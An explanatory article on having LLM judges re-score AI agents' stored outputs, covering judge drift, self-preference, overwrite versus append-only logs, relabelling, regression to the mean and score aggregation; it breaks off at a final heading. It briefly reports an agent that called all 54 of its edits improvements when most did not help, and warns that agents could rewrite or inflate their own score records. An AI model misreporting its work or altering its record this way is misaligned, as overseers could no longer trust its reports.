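# Having AI agents re-score their own past outputs: methods, biases and reliability

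## What re-scoring past outputs means and where it is done

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next, using a memory and tools such as a search engine or a database. Agents produce answers, plans, code and logs. Re-scoring past outputs means saving this material, having a language model grade parts of it again later, and storing the new grades next to the old ones. Developers do this to check quality. Some also pass the grades back to the agent so that it repeats what scored well and avoids what did not.

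The language model that does the grading is the judge. It may be the model that wrote the output, in which case the judging is self-evaluation, or it may be a different one. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe the judge's work with a short formula:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the thing being evaluated, and C is the context that accompanies it in the prompt, such as instructions, a scale and sometimes earlier conversation. The symbol ⊕ means combining the two, and P is the language model that produces an evaluation E from the combined prompt. E is often a number, commonly from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, but it can also be a yes or no, or a choice between two outputs. In re-scoring, x stays the same, but C, P and E can all change.

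### One answer, four scores

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers customers' emails. On 4 November a customer asks whether she can return opened headphones. The agent replies that she can, within 30 days, if she has the receipt. A judge reads both messages and gives the reply 8 out of 10. This is the first score, which an output receives when the agent produces it.

On 5 December the shop has the judge go through all of November's replies again. Whatever the headphones reply receives this time is a retrospective score. The score history is the record of every score the reply has ever received, with the date, the version of the judge and the material that the judge read. In this invented case the shop re-scores the reply three times on the same day and changes at most one thing each time:

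| Date | Judge | What the judge read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | version 1 | question and reply | 8 |
| 5 December | version 1 | question and reply | 7 |
| 5 December | version 2, with a stricter rubric | question and reply | 5 |
| 5 December | version 2, with a stricter rubric | question, reply and the shop's returns policy | 2 |

The drop from 8 to 7 is random variation. A language model samples each next word from a range of probable ones, so the same judge with the same prompt may give a different score the second time.

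The score dropped from 7 to 5 because the judge changed. Version 2 takes marks off for missing detail, and the reply left out who pays the postage. A judge changes whenever the model behind it changes or the developer rewrites its instructions. Gu and colleagues warn that even minor changes to a prompt can make results unstable.

The last drop, from 5 to 2, comes from new information. The shop's policy had always excluded opened headphones, but the judge did not have the policy until the fourth scoring.

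A change in the agent cannot explain any of these drops, since the reply is the same text throughout. If the shop had kept only the 8 and the 2, it would know that the score had fallen by six points but not what caused the fall. Even with the full table, the fall from 7 to 5 could be chance if version 1's scores regularly vary by two points from one day to the next. The shop would need to repeat the scoring several times to find out.

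### Where stored scores come from and who uses them

The most literal form of re-scoring is a feature of the software developers use to monitor their agents, usually called "backfill". Databricks' *Backfill historical traces with scorers* documents a function, still in beta, that applies "new or updated scorers to historical traces". A trace is the log of one run. The developer chooses the scorers, the dates and the share of runs to score. If the developer gives no dates, the function covers only the last seven days. Wochinger (2026), in *Run evaluators on historical observations*, announced a similar option for the monitoring tool Langfuse in September 2026. LangChain's LangSmith also has one, but it is available only when the developer sets up the scoring rule. The shop could run its December re-scoring on tools like these. What the agent then does with the scores depends on the system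 around it.

A memory bank stores past episodes, or lessons from them, and the agent retrieves the relevant ones when it meets a similar task. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, class this as training-free learning because it changes the agent's memory without changing the underlying model's weights.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an early design, divides the work among three components. An Actor attempts the task and an Evaluator scores the attempt. A Self-Reflection model then reads the attempt and its score and writes a short lesson, such as that one early action caused the later errors and another would have been better. The lesson goes into memory, which usually holds only one to three lessons, and the Actor reads this memory before trying again. The loop ends when the Evaluator passes an attempt.

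Whether the scoring in Reflexion counts as self-evaluation depends on the Evaluator, which can be a language model, an exact-match comparison with the right answer, or a hand-written rule. For household tasks in a text-based simulation, one such rule triggered reflection if the agent had repeated the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks using this crude rule rather than a model's opinion.

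*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) relies on a model's judgment for all its scoring. After each run, the system gives a language model the task and the record of the attempt, but no correct answer, and asks whether the run succeeded. It then draws a reusable strategy from a run judged successful or a warning from one judged a failure. The system writes each lesson as a title, a one-sentence description and a fuller explanation, and simply adds it to the bank. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves the lessons from the most similar earlier tasks and reads them as part of its instructions. The method raised success rates over those of an agent without memory, but the model judges each run only once, so there is no second score to catch a failure it mistakes for a success.

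The design is still in use. In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) included a version of it among five kinds of memory available to agents at Meta's research lab. In this version too, the model that did the work judges each attempt when it ends and writes up to three lessons. The researchers tested the whole system on 398 tasks, 97 of which were banking customer-service conversations fairly similar to the shop's emails.

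Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", which is closer to re-examining past outputs. This scheduled process reviews past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and reorganises the agent's memory. Anthropic describes it as a search for patterns across sessions and does not mention giving each session a new score.

In a **work loop**, the agent repeatedly proposes changes to something, such as a web page, a prompt or a codebase, and a judge decides which changes to keep. Loops differ in who reads the judge's earlier decisions.

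The smallest loop runs inside a single task. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, then criticises and revises it for up to four rounds. The revision prompt contains every earlier draft and its criticism, so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The criticism prompt contains only the task and the newest draft, so earlier drafts are not scored again.

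*Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), a guide from OpenAI, describes a similar loop that revises the agent's instructions. The agent summarises sections of a drug-approval document, and four graders mark each summary, including a language-model judge that scores from 0 to 1. Using only the first scores given to each summary, the system rewrites the agent's prompt until the combined score passes a threshold such as 0.8, or until it reaches a limit such as ten retries and alerts an engineer.

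In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had a stronger model judge an agent's work with its own past verdicts in view. The agent edited a sign-up page to raise the number of sign-ups, and they compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an edit. The first accepted the agent's own report. In the second, the stronger model decided after reading the full text of the page, the edit and its past verdicts. The third measured the change in sign-ups among simulated users, in a part of the system that the agent could not reach. Because the stronger model always saw its past verdicts, the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of everything else it read.

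*Admitted Is Not Effective* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent receives past verdicts on its own proposals. After every ten proposed code changes, the agent suggests new working rules for a team of coding agents. A gate that combines automatic checks with a language-model judge then admits or rejects each suggestion. An append-only ledger, whose existing entries cannot be edited, records each suggestion, the evidence for it, the decision and the reason, and the next round starts with the previous round's rejections. To keep the evidence comparable between rounds, the researchers also froze the prompt of the reviewer whose comments supply it, which removes one common cause of change in a judge.

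The ledger had no retrospective scores, however. It recorded why the gate had admitted each rule but not whether the rule later reduced the problem it was meant to fix. Over 40 rounds, the loop made 46 additions and no deletions. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing evidence. The space limit on rules was also too high to force any deletions.

Training processes use stored outputs and their scores to update a model's weights. Old scores go out of date because the judge is often being trained too. *PEBBLE* (2021), a method for teaching simulated robots from a trainer's feedback, relabels all past experience, recomputing its scores whenever the scoring model changes. The scorer in *PEBBLE* is a learned reward function rather than a language model, but the problem is the same.

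*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies a related idea to language models that grade their own training data. The initial model supplies the examples of poor answers, and a further-trained "future" model supplies candidates for the good examples. The current model scores the answers in the first phase of each round.

### Consistency and accuracy

A judge is consistent if it gives the same output the same score a second time, and accurate if the score matches an outside standard, such as a test result or a careful human label. Version 1 of the shop's judge gave 8 and then 7 to a reply that misinformed the customer, so it was fairly consistent but quite inaccurate.

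In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT give feedback on its own solutions to maths problems. The feedback was "everything looks good" 94 percent of the time, although ChatGPT had solved only 74.8 percent of the problems. If both figures cover the same set, then out of every 1,000 solutions 252 were wrong, and the model found fault with at most 60. It therefore approved at least 192 of the wrong ones, or at least 76 percent. This share is the judge's leniency, the probability that it approves a wrong output. Revising the solutions based on this feedback raised the solve rate by 0.2 percentage points. The gain was more than 5 points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

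They did not ask for feedback on the same solutions twice, but a judge that objects so rarely would look consistent even if its objections were random. If it objected to a random 6 percent of solutions each time, two passes would agree on about 89 percent of them (0.94² + 0.06²). Park and Choi's agent was even less critical. It described its edit as an improvement in all 54 cycles of the experiment, although sign-ups stayed flat or fell in 56 percent of them. Its reports were perfectly consistent but gave no information about which edits had worked.

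A judge's accuracy does not determine how consistent its verdicts are. Ouyang and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with the true outcomes on a set of online-shopping tasks and found that 72.7 percent were correct. If the judge makes the same mistakes every time, a second pass over the same runs would agree with the first completely. If each verdict instead has an independent 72.7 percent chance of being right, the two passes would agree on only about 60 percent of runs (0.727² + 0.273²).

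Repeating the question exposes random errors, but systematic ones can come back unchanged. Park and Choi recount three such biases from earlier work on language-model judges:

- Position bias is a preference for an output because of where it stands in the prompt, for example first of two, so it matters mainly when the judge compares outputs.
- Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers whether or not the extra words add anything.
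- Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it, or a similar model, wrote, and it grows with the model's ability to recognise its own writing.

If the shop's judge and agent are the same model, self-preference may have inflated both the first score of 8 and the score of 7.

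## Whether to overwrite, append or relabel stored scores

When the shop's judge gives the headphones reply a 7 in December, the database already holds an 8 from November. The software can overwrite the 8 or append the 7 as a new dated entry. The shop can also relabel, which means running the current judge over every stored reply so that every reply has a score from the same judge. The new scores from relabelling must also either overwrite the old ones or be appended to them.

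| Design | What it preserves | What it loses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | The newest score of each output | All earlier scores, and any sign that the score changed | One judge call per output re-scored |
| Append | Every score | Nothing, but users need a rule for which score counts | The same judge calls, plus a little storage |
| Relabel | A complete set of scores from one judge | The earlier scores, if the run overwrites them | One judge call per stored output at every change of judge |

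### How current software stores a second score

Some products overwrite old scores by design. Respan's *Create or update a log score* describes a logging service that keeps one score for each combination of log, evaluator and scorer, and overwrites it when a new score arrives for the same combination. If the shop ran version 1 of its judge twice under one evaluator name, the 7 would replace the 8, and the shop would lose its only evidence of how much that judge varies. The service would keep scores from both versions only if the developer had registered version 2 as a new evaluator.

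Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can either append new scores to a stored log or overwrite the old ones. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, it appends unless the developer chooses to overwrite. For scores edited by hand, UK AISI's *Log Files* describes a history that keeps the original value and every later edit, with fields for the editor's name and reason.

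MLflow, another tool for tracking AI systems, has one function that changes a score in place and another that overrides it. The override adds a new score, marks the old one invalid and otherwise leaves it untouched, so that developers can later use the judge's mistakes to train a better judge. This works well for corrections, such as when a human reviewer finds that the judge misread a reply, but less well for routine re-scoring. November's 8 was a valid result for version 1, which was given only the question and the reply, and an "invalid" label would hide that.

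Appending adds very little overhead. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building coding agents, reports that saving an event to its append-only log takes less than a millisecond, which is negligible next to a call to a language model. Long agent logs do take up disk space, but much of it is repetition. UK AISI shrank the logs of typical agent benchmarks about tenfold by storing repeated messages once and compressing the rest. Privacy is a more awkward problem, because a permanent record also preserves customers' words. A shop that must delete personal data on request should store the text separately from the scores.

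### What each entry needs

An appended score is useful only if the entry shows how it came about. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that, without version records, developers may credit a model with an improvement that really came from a change in the evaluation. The entry for the last scoring of the headphones reply could look like this:

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
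|---|---|---|
| Output identifier | reply 1104-17 | Links all scores of the same reply |
| Exact output text | The full reply as sent | Lets a later judge score the same words |
| Judge model and prompt version | Model name and release, rubric version 2 | Separates a new judge from a new opinion |
| What the judge read | Question, reply, returns policy | Explains changes due to new information |
| Score | 2 out of 10 | |
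| Reason | The reply promises a return that the policy excludes | Lets a person check the judgment |
| Evidence | The policy's clause on opened headphones | Points to something outside the judge's opinion |
| Date | 5 December, 14:10 | Puts the entries in order |

Existing formats cover part of this. OpenTelemetry's *gen ai*, a list of shared field names for monitoring data, has fields for the metric's name, the score, a readable label such as "pass", and the evaluator's explanation. MLflow also records whether the score came from a person, a program or a language-model judge. If the developer doesn't specify the source, MLflow's basic logging function labels it as "code", which would make a judge's opinion look like the result of a test. MLflow has a separate field for errors, so developers need not record a failed call to the judge as a score of zero.

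The prompt version is especially important to record because a rubric can change what a score means without changing the scale. *RARE* (2026) describes a training method for open-ended writing in which a language model periodically rewrites the judge's rubric. Under the rewriting prompt, the model must keep the number of criteria and the maximum points, but move the boundaries between score levels towards whatever now separates weak scripts from strong ones. A 7 given before a rewrite and a 7 given after it may describe work of different quality. RARE therefore gives each rubric a version number and records the training step at which it took effect.

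### Calculating a current score from the log

Users of the record usually want one number per output, and an append-only log can supply it without edits to past entries. Software engineers call this technique event sourcing. *ESAA* (2026), which applies it to coding agents, defines it as recording every change as a permanent event and deriving the current state from those events. A bank likewise calculates a balance from the transactions and never alters a past transaction to correct the balance.

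For scores, the program reads all entries for an output and applies a rule. Three possible rules are:

- latest(o) = the score in output o's most recent entry
- first(o) = the score in output o's earliest entry
- same-judge(o, v, c) = the average of output o's scores from judge version v reading material c

If an entry corrects an earlier one, the rule skips the earlier one. The result can be discarded, since the program can always calculate it again. The program can also stop partway through the log. *L3M* (2026), a system for self-improving agents, rewinds a session by running its usual calculation over only the earlier records, and the shop could recover its scores as they stood on 30 November in the same way. None of this requires new judge calls because the scores are already in the entries.

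The choice of rule can decide which output looks better. Suppose the shop switched to version 2 of its judge on 1 December. The judge scored reply A in November and reply B just after the switch. On 5 December the shop filled in the missing scores, and the judge read only the question and the reply each time:

| Date | Reply | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | A | version 1 | 8 |
| 2 December | B | version 2 | 6 |
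| 5 December | A | version 2 | 6 |
| 5 December | B | version 1 | 8 |

Reply A leads B by 8 to 6 under the first-score rule but trails by 6 to 8 under the latest-score rule. When the same judge version scores both replies, they tie, at 8 each with version 1 and 6 each with version 2. The two-point gap comes entirely from version 2 being stricter. An agent told to imitate the better reply would copy A or B depending on the rule, with no good reason to prefer either.

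If the shop had overwritten its scores, it would now have a 6 for A and an 8 for B and could not discover the tie. Relabelling both replies with version 2 would reveal the tie, but if the new scores overwrote the version 1 scores, the shop would no longer know how much stricter version 2 was.

### Relabelling in PEBBLE

The standard example of relabelling is still *PEBBLE*. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent, here a simulated robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Training proceeds as follows:

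1. The robot explores on its own, earning reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The program stores every step in a replay buffer, a store of past experience.
2. The teacher looks at pairs of short clips of the robot's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The program adjusts the reward model, which supplies the robot's rewards, to fit all the teacher's choices so far.
4. The program runs the updated reward model over the entire replay buffer and replaces every stored reward.
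5. The robot continues to act and learns from random samples of old and new steps. After a set number of rounds, the program returns to step 2.

In step 3, the reward model gives each clip a total reward, R₀ or R₁, and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₀ + e^R₁)

If clip 0's rewards total 1 and clip 1's total 2, for example, the model predicts a 73 percent chance that the teacher prefers clip 1. If the teacher keeps choosing clip 0 in such cases, training raises clip 0's rewards relative to clip 1's.

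Step 4 matters because the robot reuses old experience. Suppose an early reward model scored a leg movement 0.9 and the current one scores it 0.2. Without relabelling, the buffer would contain both scores for the same movement, and the robot would learn from conflicting rewards. An earlier approach avoided this by learning only from fresh experience, but it needed much more experience to learn.

PEBBLE tested relabelling with an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. The experiment used ten runs of a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk, with 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher. Relabelling significantly improved performance, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. This was a direct test of re-scoring stored experience, but it dates from 2021 and didn't involve a language-model judge.

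Two features of PEBBLE do not automatically carry over to language-model judges. First, each new reward model had learned from more of the teacher's choices than the last, so there was good reason to trust the newer rewards. But a new version of a language-model judge may be worse than the old one. Second, PEBBLE discarded only the calculated rewards. It kept the teacher's choices, which were the evidence for those rewards, in a growing data set.

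### Relabelling with language models

Relabelling continues in methods that use language models, often in a reduced form. *PRIMT* (2025) follows PEBBLE closely but gets its preferences from foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. The foundation models compare behaviours, and a separate reward model relabels the buffer, so the foundation models, which take more compute to run, do not have to reprocess everything.

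*GFlowPO* (2026), a method for finding better prompts, recomputes only part of each score. A prompt's reward is the product of its measured performance on a set of examples and its probability under a language model given the current instructions. Measuring performance takes a lot of computation, but the result stays the same, so the program stores it. The probability changes whenever the instructions do, so the program recalculates it every round, which takes little computation. The shop could split its judge in a similar way, storing the result of a factual check against a fixed policy document and re-scoring only the criteria whose wording has changed.

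*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) uses language-model evaluators to relabel stored scores, and improves agents and evaluators together. At each checkpoint, candidate evaluators compete with the current one on a fixed set of items with objective or human labels. When a new evaluator wins, the system erases only the scores that depended on the old one. It re-scores an old agent's saved outputs only when the search returns to that agent, which reduces evaluator calls and avoids rerunning the agent. The competition also tests whether a new evaluator is better before its scores replace the old ones, which a routine evaluator update does not do.

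Public rankings face the same problem. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a new method for calculating one of its AI model scores, using every assistant turn that can be judged. The old score did not reflect that the newest models need fewer corrections. Arena promised to publish backfilled scores so that readers could compare models under the new method.

Developers can avoid relabelling stored scores by freezing the judge. In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) tuned a judge on clothing-shopping tasks with known results, froze it, and used it to guide 40 rounds of changes to an agent's program on other shopping tasks. A changed program replaced the current best only if it scored higher than the stored best score, which is a fair comparison only while the judge stays the same. Starting from an unimproved program, the agents reached a mean true reward of 0.78, compared with 0.70 with an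 untuned judge. Both judges were frozen, so the result supports tuning a judge beforehand but does not show that freezing it works better than updating it.

Freezing the judge also preserves its faults. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes VeriFine, a system that revises its judge's rubric when the trained model stops improving and asks human experts to settle disagreements. On driving-reasoning data, the revision raised the judge's correlation with human ratings from 0.55 to 0.85. After a gain that large, keeping the old judge just to keep scores comparable would be hard to justify.

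A statistical adjustment can sometimes make stored scores comparable without repeated re-scoring. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) tested versions of an agent's program on only some of the available tasks, then used a fixed statistical model to estimate each version's score on the full set. Plain averages ranked the versions about as well overall but were substantially worse at identifying the ten best. The adjustment corrected for versions being tested on unequal sets of tasks. To correct for a change of judge, a similar model would need outputs that both judges had scored.

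"Relabelling" has another meaning in this literature. In hindsight relabelling, the program changes the task attached to an experience. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues, 2020) analyses this method mathematically, and *AgentHER* (2026) applies it to language-model agents. In *AgentHER*, one model writes a new request that the agent's failed attempt would have satisfied, and another checks the match. The headphones reply could become a correct answer to a question about unopened headphones. That may make a useful training example, but it does not re-score what the agent told the original customer.

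### The cost of relabelling 10,000 outputs

The cost of a relabelling run depends mainly on how much the judge has to read:

cost = N × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Providers charge by the token, which is a word fragment. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 customer-service replies, reading 1,500 tokens for each (the rubric, question, reply and policy) and writing 200. The run uses 15 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. At assumed prices of $2 and $10 per million, it costs $30 + $20 = $50. If each call takes four seconds and 20 calls run at once, scoring takes about 33 minutes.

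Full agent logs cost much more to re-score. At 50,000 input tokens each, the same run costs about $1,020, and repeating it for a judge that changes every month would cost roughly $12,000 a year.

Frequency matters even more in an automated search that changes its judge as it goes. Re-scoring everything after each new evaluation would take about 50 million judge calls by the time the archive reached 10,000 scores (1 + 2 + … + 9,999). *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* instead spaces its checkpoints further and further apart. If the number of evaluations grows by a factor ρ between checkpoints, the total re-scoring for a budget of B evaluations is at most

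B + B/ρ + B/ρ² + … = ρB/(ρ − 1)

With ρ = 2 and B = 10,000, that is at most 20,000 calls.

### The case for append-only records

Park and Choi forbid overwriting in their design for long-running agents. They call an editable record a "lie generator" because the agent can change its account of the past to fit what it says now. An append-only log preserves the original entries, such as a week with no sign-ups, so a person can later reconstruct what happened. Any summary has to be computed from the log by a fixed calculation.

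The point about reconstruction hardly needs an experiment, since nobody can recover a score that the software has erased. But Park and Choi did not test whether agents do better work with append-only records. Their experiment varied only how the system judged the agent's edits. They describe the append-only rule as an unvalidated design note, based on six weeks of observing one deployment.

An agent that cannot change an old score of 2 may still be able to add an inflated 9, which would then count as the current score under the latest-score rule. Preventing this requires restricting who can write to the log. In *L3M*, a single component appends records, while models and tools can only send it signals. In *ESAA*, the agent proposes changes, and a conventional program checks and applies them. In the shop, the scoring program, but not the agent that answers customers, would need permission to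 add entries.

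## Choosing which outputs to re-score and how to combine the scores

Relabelling covers every stored output, but a team with long agent logs may be able to re-score only some of them. It might check the highest-scoring replies before the agent copies them, or re-score the lowest-scoring ones in case they were underrated. Either choice can bias the record even if each judgment is fair, because whether a reply gets a second score depends on its first.

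### Why the best output usually scores lower the second time

Treat each score as the reply's true quality q plus a random error e:

first score: x₁ = q + e₁  
retrospective score: x₂ = q + e₂

The errors in the two scores are independent and average zero, so neither score is biased. But the reply with the highest first score of ten replies probably was both good and had an error that raised its score. When the judge scores it again, its quality is the same but the new error is unlikely to be as favorable, so the second score tends to be lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

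To calculate the expected fall, suppose that quality and error follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with standard deviations σ_q and σ, and that the average score is μ. The share of the variation in scores that comes from quality is

r = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ²)

A reply's expected quality lies only a fraction r of the way from the average to its first score, so

expected second score = μ + r(x₁ − μ)  
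expected fall = (1 − r)(x₁ − μ)

The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of one point, scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 points, and r is 0.5. The top score is then on average about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 points above the mean, and half of that, 1.09 points, is error.

If the shop's replies average 6, the highest-scored of ten would get about 8.2 at first and 7.1 the second time. The second score would be lower in roughly four cases out of five. In the record, it would look as if the reply had got worse or the judge had become stricter. The lowest-scored of the ten would rise by 1.09 points for the same reason, which would look like an improvement.

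Assuming equal spreads is realistic, since *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7 percent of the variance in its judges' scores to random variation. The figures would differ somewhat on a real scale that stops at 10.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options have the same true value and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average. This error shrinks slowly as the options' true values differ more. When they are spaced one standard deviation apart, it is still 0.54. Smith and Winkler first published this figure as 0.22 and corrected it in 2007.

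Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small, reused set of test questions. With a set of 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that set than on 600 fresh questions. With 256 questions the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, sorting bank customers' messages, the 16-question score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on fresh questions did not improve. These tests compared answers with known correct ones instead of using a judge, so the errors came from the choice of questions. A judge's random errors would inflate the selected version's score further.

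Picking the highest scores across different tasks may also favor easily scored questions over good answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts, once each. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the scores, so a high score may reflect the question more than the answer. Choosing the top-scored answer to each prompt achieved only 21 percent of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have, partly because two answers to the same prompt received identical scores 67 percent of the time. A shop looking for good examples should therefore compare replies to similar questions and use the average score for those questions to estimate how far high scores will fall on re-scoring.

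### Re-scoring only the failures

Suppose the judge only passes or fails each reply, and the shop re-scores the failures until they pass, up to three tries in all. A bad reply has a 20 percent chance of passing each time. The chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

or about 49 percent. Out of 1,000 bad replies, 200 pass the first time, 160 the second and 128 the third. The shop's pass rate rises with each round although no reply has changed. In effect the judge's leniency has gone from 20 to 49 percent without any change in the judge.

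The rule does help good replies. If they pass 80 percent of the time, three tries let 99 percent of them through. The trouble is that it corrects mistakes in one direction only, because a bad reply that passes by luck never gets a second look. Other ways of using three independent verdicts strike a different balance:

| Rule | Good replies approved | Bad replies approved |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 80% | 20% |
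| Any pass in three | 99% | 49% |
| At least two passes in three | 90% | 10% |
| Three passes in three | 51% | 1% |

Taking the majority of three verdicts improves both figures, but the shop has to collect verdicts until two agree, for passes as well as failures.

A test can stop early without this bias. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) presents one for agents that edit their own instructions. The program runs the old and new instructions on the same tasks and starts with a stake of 1. Whenever only one version gets a task right, the program multiplies the stake by 1.5 if it was the new version and by 0.5 if it was the old one. It adopts the new version if the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20, however often the program checks. In runs where no real improvement was available, accepting every higher score led to 13 to 21 useless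 or harmful changes per run, while the test accepted almost none.

The shop could use a similar rule for its verdicts, scoring a reply repeatedly until either passes or failures lead by three. It would then approve the reply if passes lead and reject it if failures lead. A bad reply with a 20 percent chance of passing each time it is scored would be approved only 1.5 percent of the time, and a decision would take about five verdicts on average. This calculation, like the table, assumes that the judge's errors are independent from one verdict to the next.

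Stricter acceptance rules make recorded improvements more trustworthy but may not produce a better agent. Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules over complete runs, and none reliably beat keeping the best-scoring version. One, a conventional significance test, missed most of the available improvement on a question-sorting task. ZayxShawn had reported that keeping the best-scoring version made the weakest agent worse. Hu and Tang saw this in exploratory runs but could not replicate it in their preregistered ones.

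### First, latest, mean or median

Once an output has several scores, the shop needs a rule for combining them. The table compares five rules for an output that the same judge has scored three times. The comparison assumes that each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point, and that the shop decided in advance to collect three scores.

| Rule | Average error | Typical random error | Main weakness |
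|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.00 | A lucky score stays for good |
| Latest | 0 | 1.00 | Each new score can replace a better estimate |
| Highest | +0.85 | 0.75 | Rises with every extra try |
| Mean | 0 | 0.58 | One wild score can shift it |
| Median | 0 | 0.67 | Hides minority verdicts |

Keeping the highest of an output's three scores inflates its result through the optimizer's curse, just as picking the highest-scoring of three options does. The inflation grows from 0.56 points with two scores to 1.54 with ten, so outputs the shop has re-scored more often look better just because they have more scores.

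The other rules no longer have zero average error when the choice of which outputs to re-score, or when to stop, depends on the scores. If the shop picks the top reply of ten and averages its first and second scores, the average still contains half of the original error, or 0.54 points. Only the second score is a fair estimate. Averaging doesn't remove the error from the stop-at-first-pass rule either. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a bad reply's average would be 0.32 instead of 0.20, because the shop stops collecting verdicts as soon as it gets a pass.

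The choice between first and latest scores has a long history in evolutionary search, where a program repeatedly alters stored solutions and keeps the better ones. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) distinguishes single evaluation, which reuses a solution's first score, from re-evaluation, which scores it again at every use. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, proved that re-evaluation can be much worse. They studied a simple program that stores one solution and replaces it whenever an altered copy scores at least as well. On a standard test problem, the program coped with frequent errors when it kept first scores, but only with very rare errors when it re-scored the stored solution at every comparison.

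Each time a good solution is re-scored, it may get an unluckily low score and lose its place to a worse solution. A lucky first score does less damage, because the program can eventually find a solution that deserves that score. This may not hold for a memory bank, where a wrong reply that got a lucky 10 can remain an example indefinitely if it is never checked again.

Antipov and Doerr's re-scoring program also used only the latest score. Programs that average all of a solution's scores have done better. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) studied programs that collect many different ways for a simulated robot to move, keeping the best of each kind. When each solution was scored only once, the collections filled up with solutions that had scored well by luck. On one walking task, thorough re-evaluation showed the collection was worse than one built from random solutions.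 Re-scoring the whole collection in every round and averaging the results gave much better collections, and on the hardest task it beat every method that did not re-score its stored solutions.

Averaging can favor a new solution with one lucky score over a stored solution that has been scored twenty times. Flageat and Cully addressed this by scoring each new solution as many times as the typical stored one. In the shop, a new reply should not replace a well-tested example because of a single 9.

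The mean is the most precise rule when errors are roughly normally distributed. The median is better when the judge occasionally makes a large error. For example, scores of 7, 7 and 1 have a mean of 5 and a median of 7. *When resampling to cope with noise, use median, not mean* (Doerr and Sutton, 2019) found the median much more robust in many situations. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice, uses the median to combine scores from three different judges, and many of those scores rest on yes-or-no decisions. With verdicts of 1, 1 and 0, the median is the majority verdict of 1, while the mean is 0.67, a score no judge gave. But the median discards information. A reply that passes 60 percent of the time and one that passes every time could both have a median of 1, so anyone who wants to know how doubtful a reply is should also look at the mean.

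### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Three scores are as good as the table suggests only if their errors are independent, and errors from the same judge often aren't. Version 1 of the shop's judge did not have the returns policy, so it would overrate the headphones reply no matter how many times the shop asked.

Let σ² be the variance of the error in one score and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two scores of the same output. The sum of k scores has an error variance of kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of their mean:

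σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The second part shrinks as k grows, while the first stays the same. With σ = 1, the variance falls as follows:

| Number of scores | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) gives a formula for the same limit: k evaluators whose biases have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Twelve evaluators with a correlation of 0.9 therefore remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Different language models share fewer errors than repeated runs of one model, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its nine-judge panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

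Repetition can also make the shop overconfident, because the spread among scores reflects only the part of the error that varies between them. If ten scores have σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the shop would estimate from their spread that their mean is typically off by 0.22 points, when the actual figure is 0.74.

For the same reason, a second score reveals only part of the error in the first. If half of the error variance repeats, then on average the top reply of ten is still overrated by 1.09 points, but its second score is only 0.54 points lower. To find the rest, the shop needs a source that does not share the judge's error, such as the returns policy or a person who knows it.

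### Rules for choosing a sample

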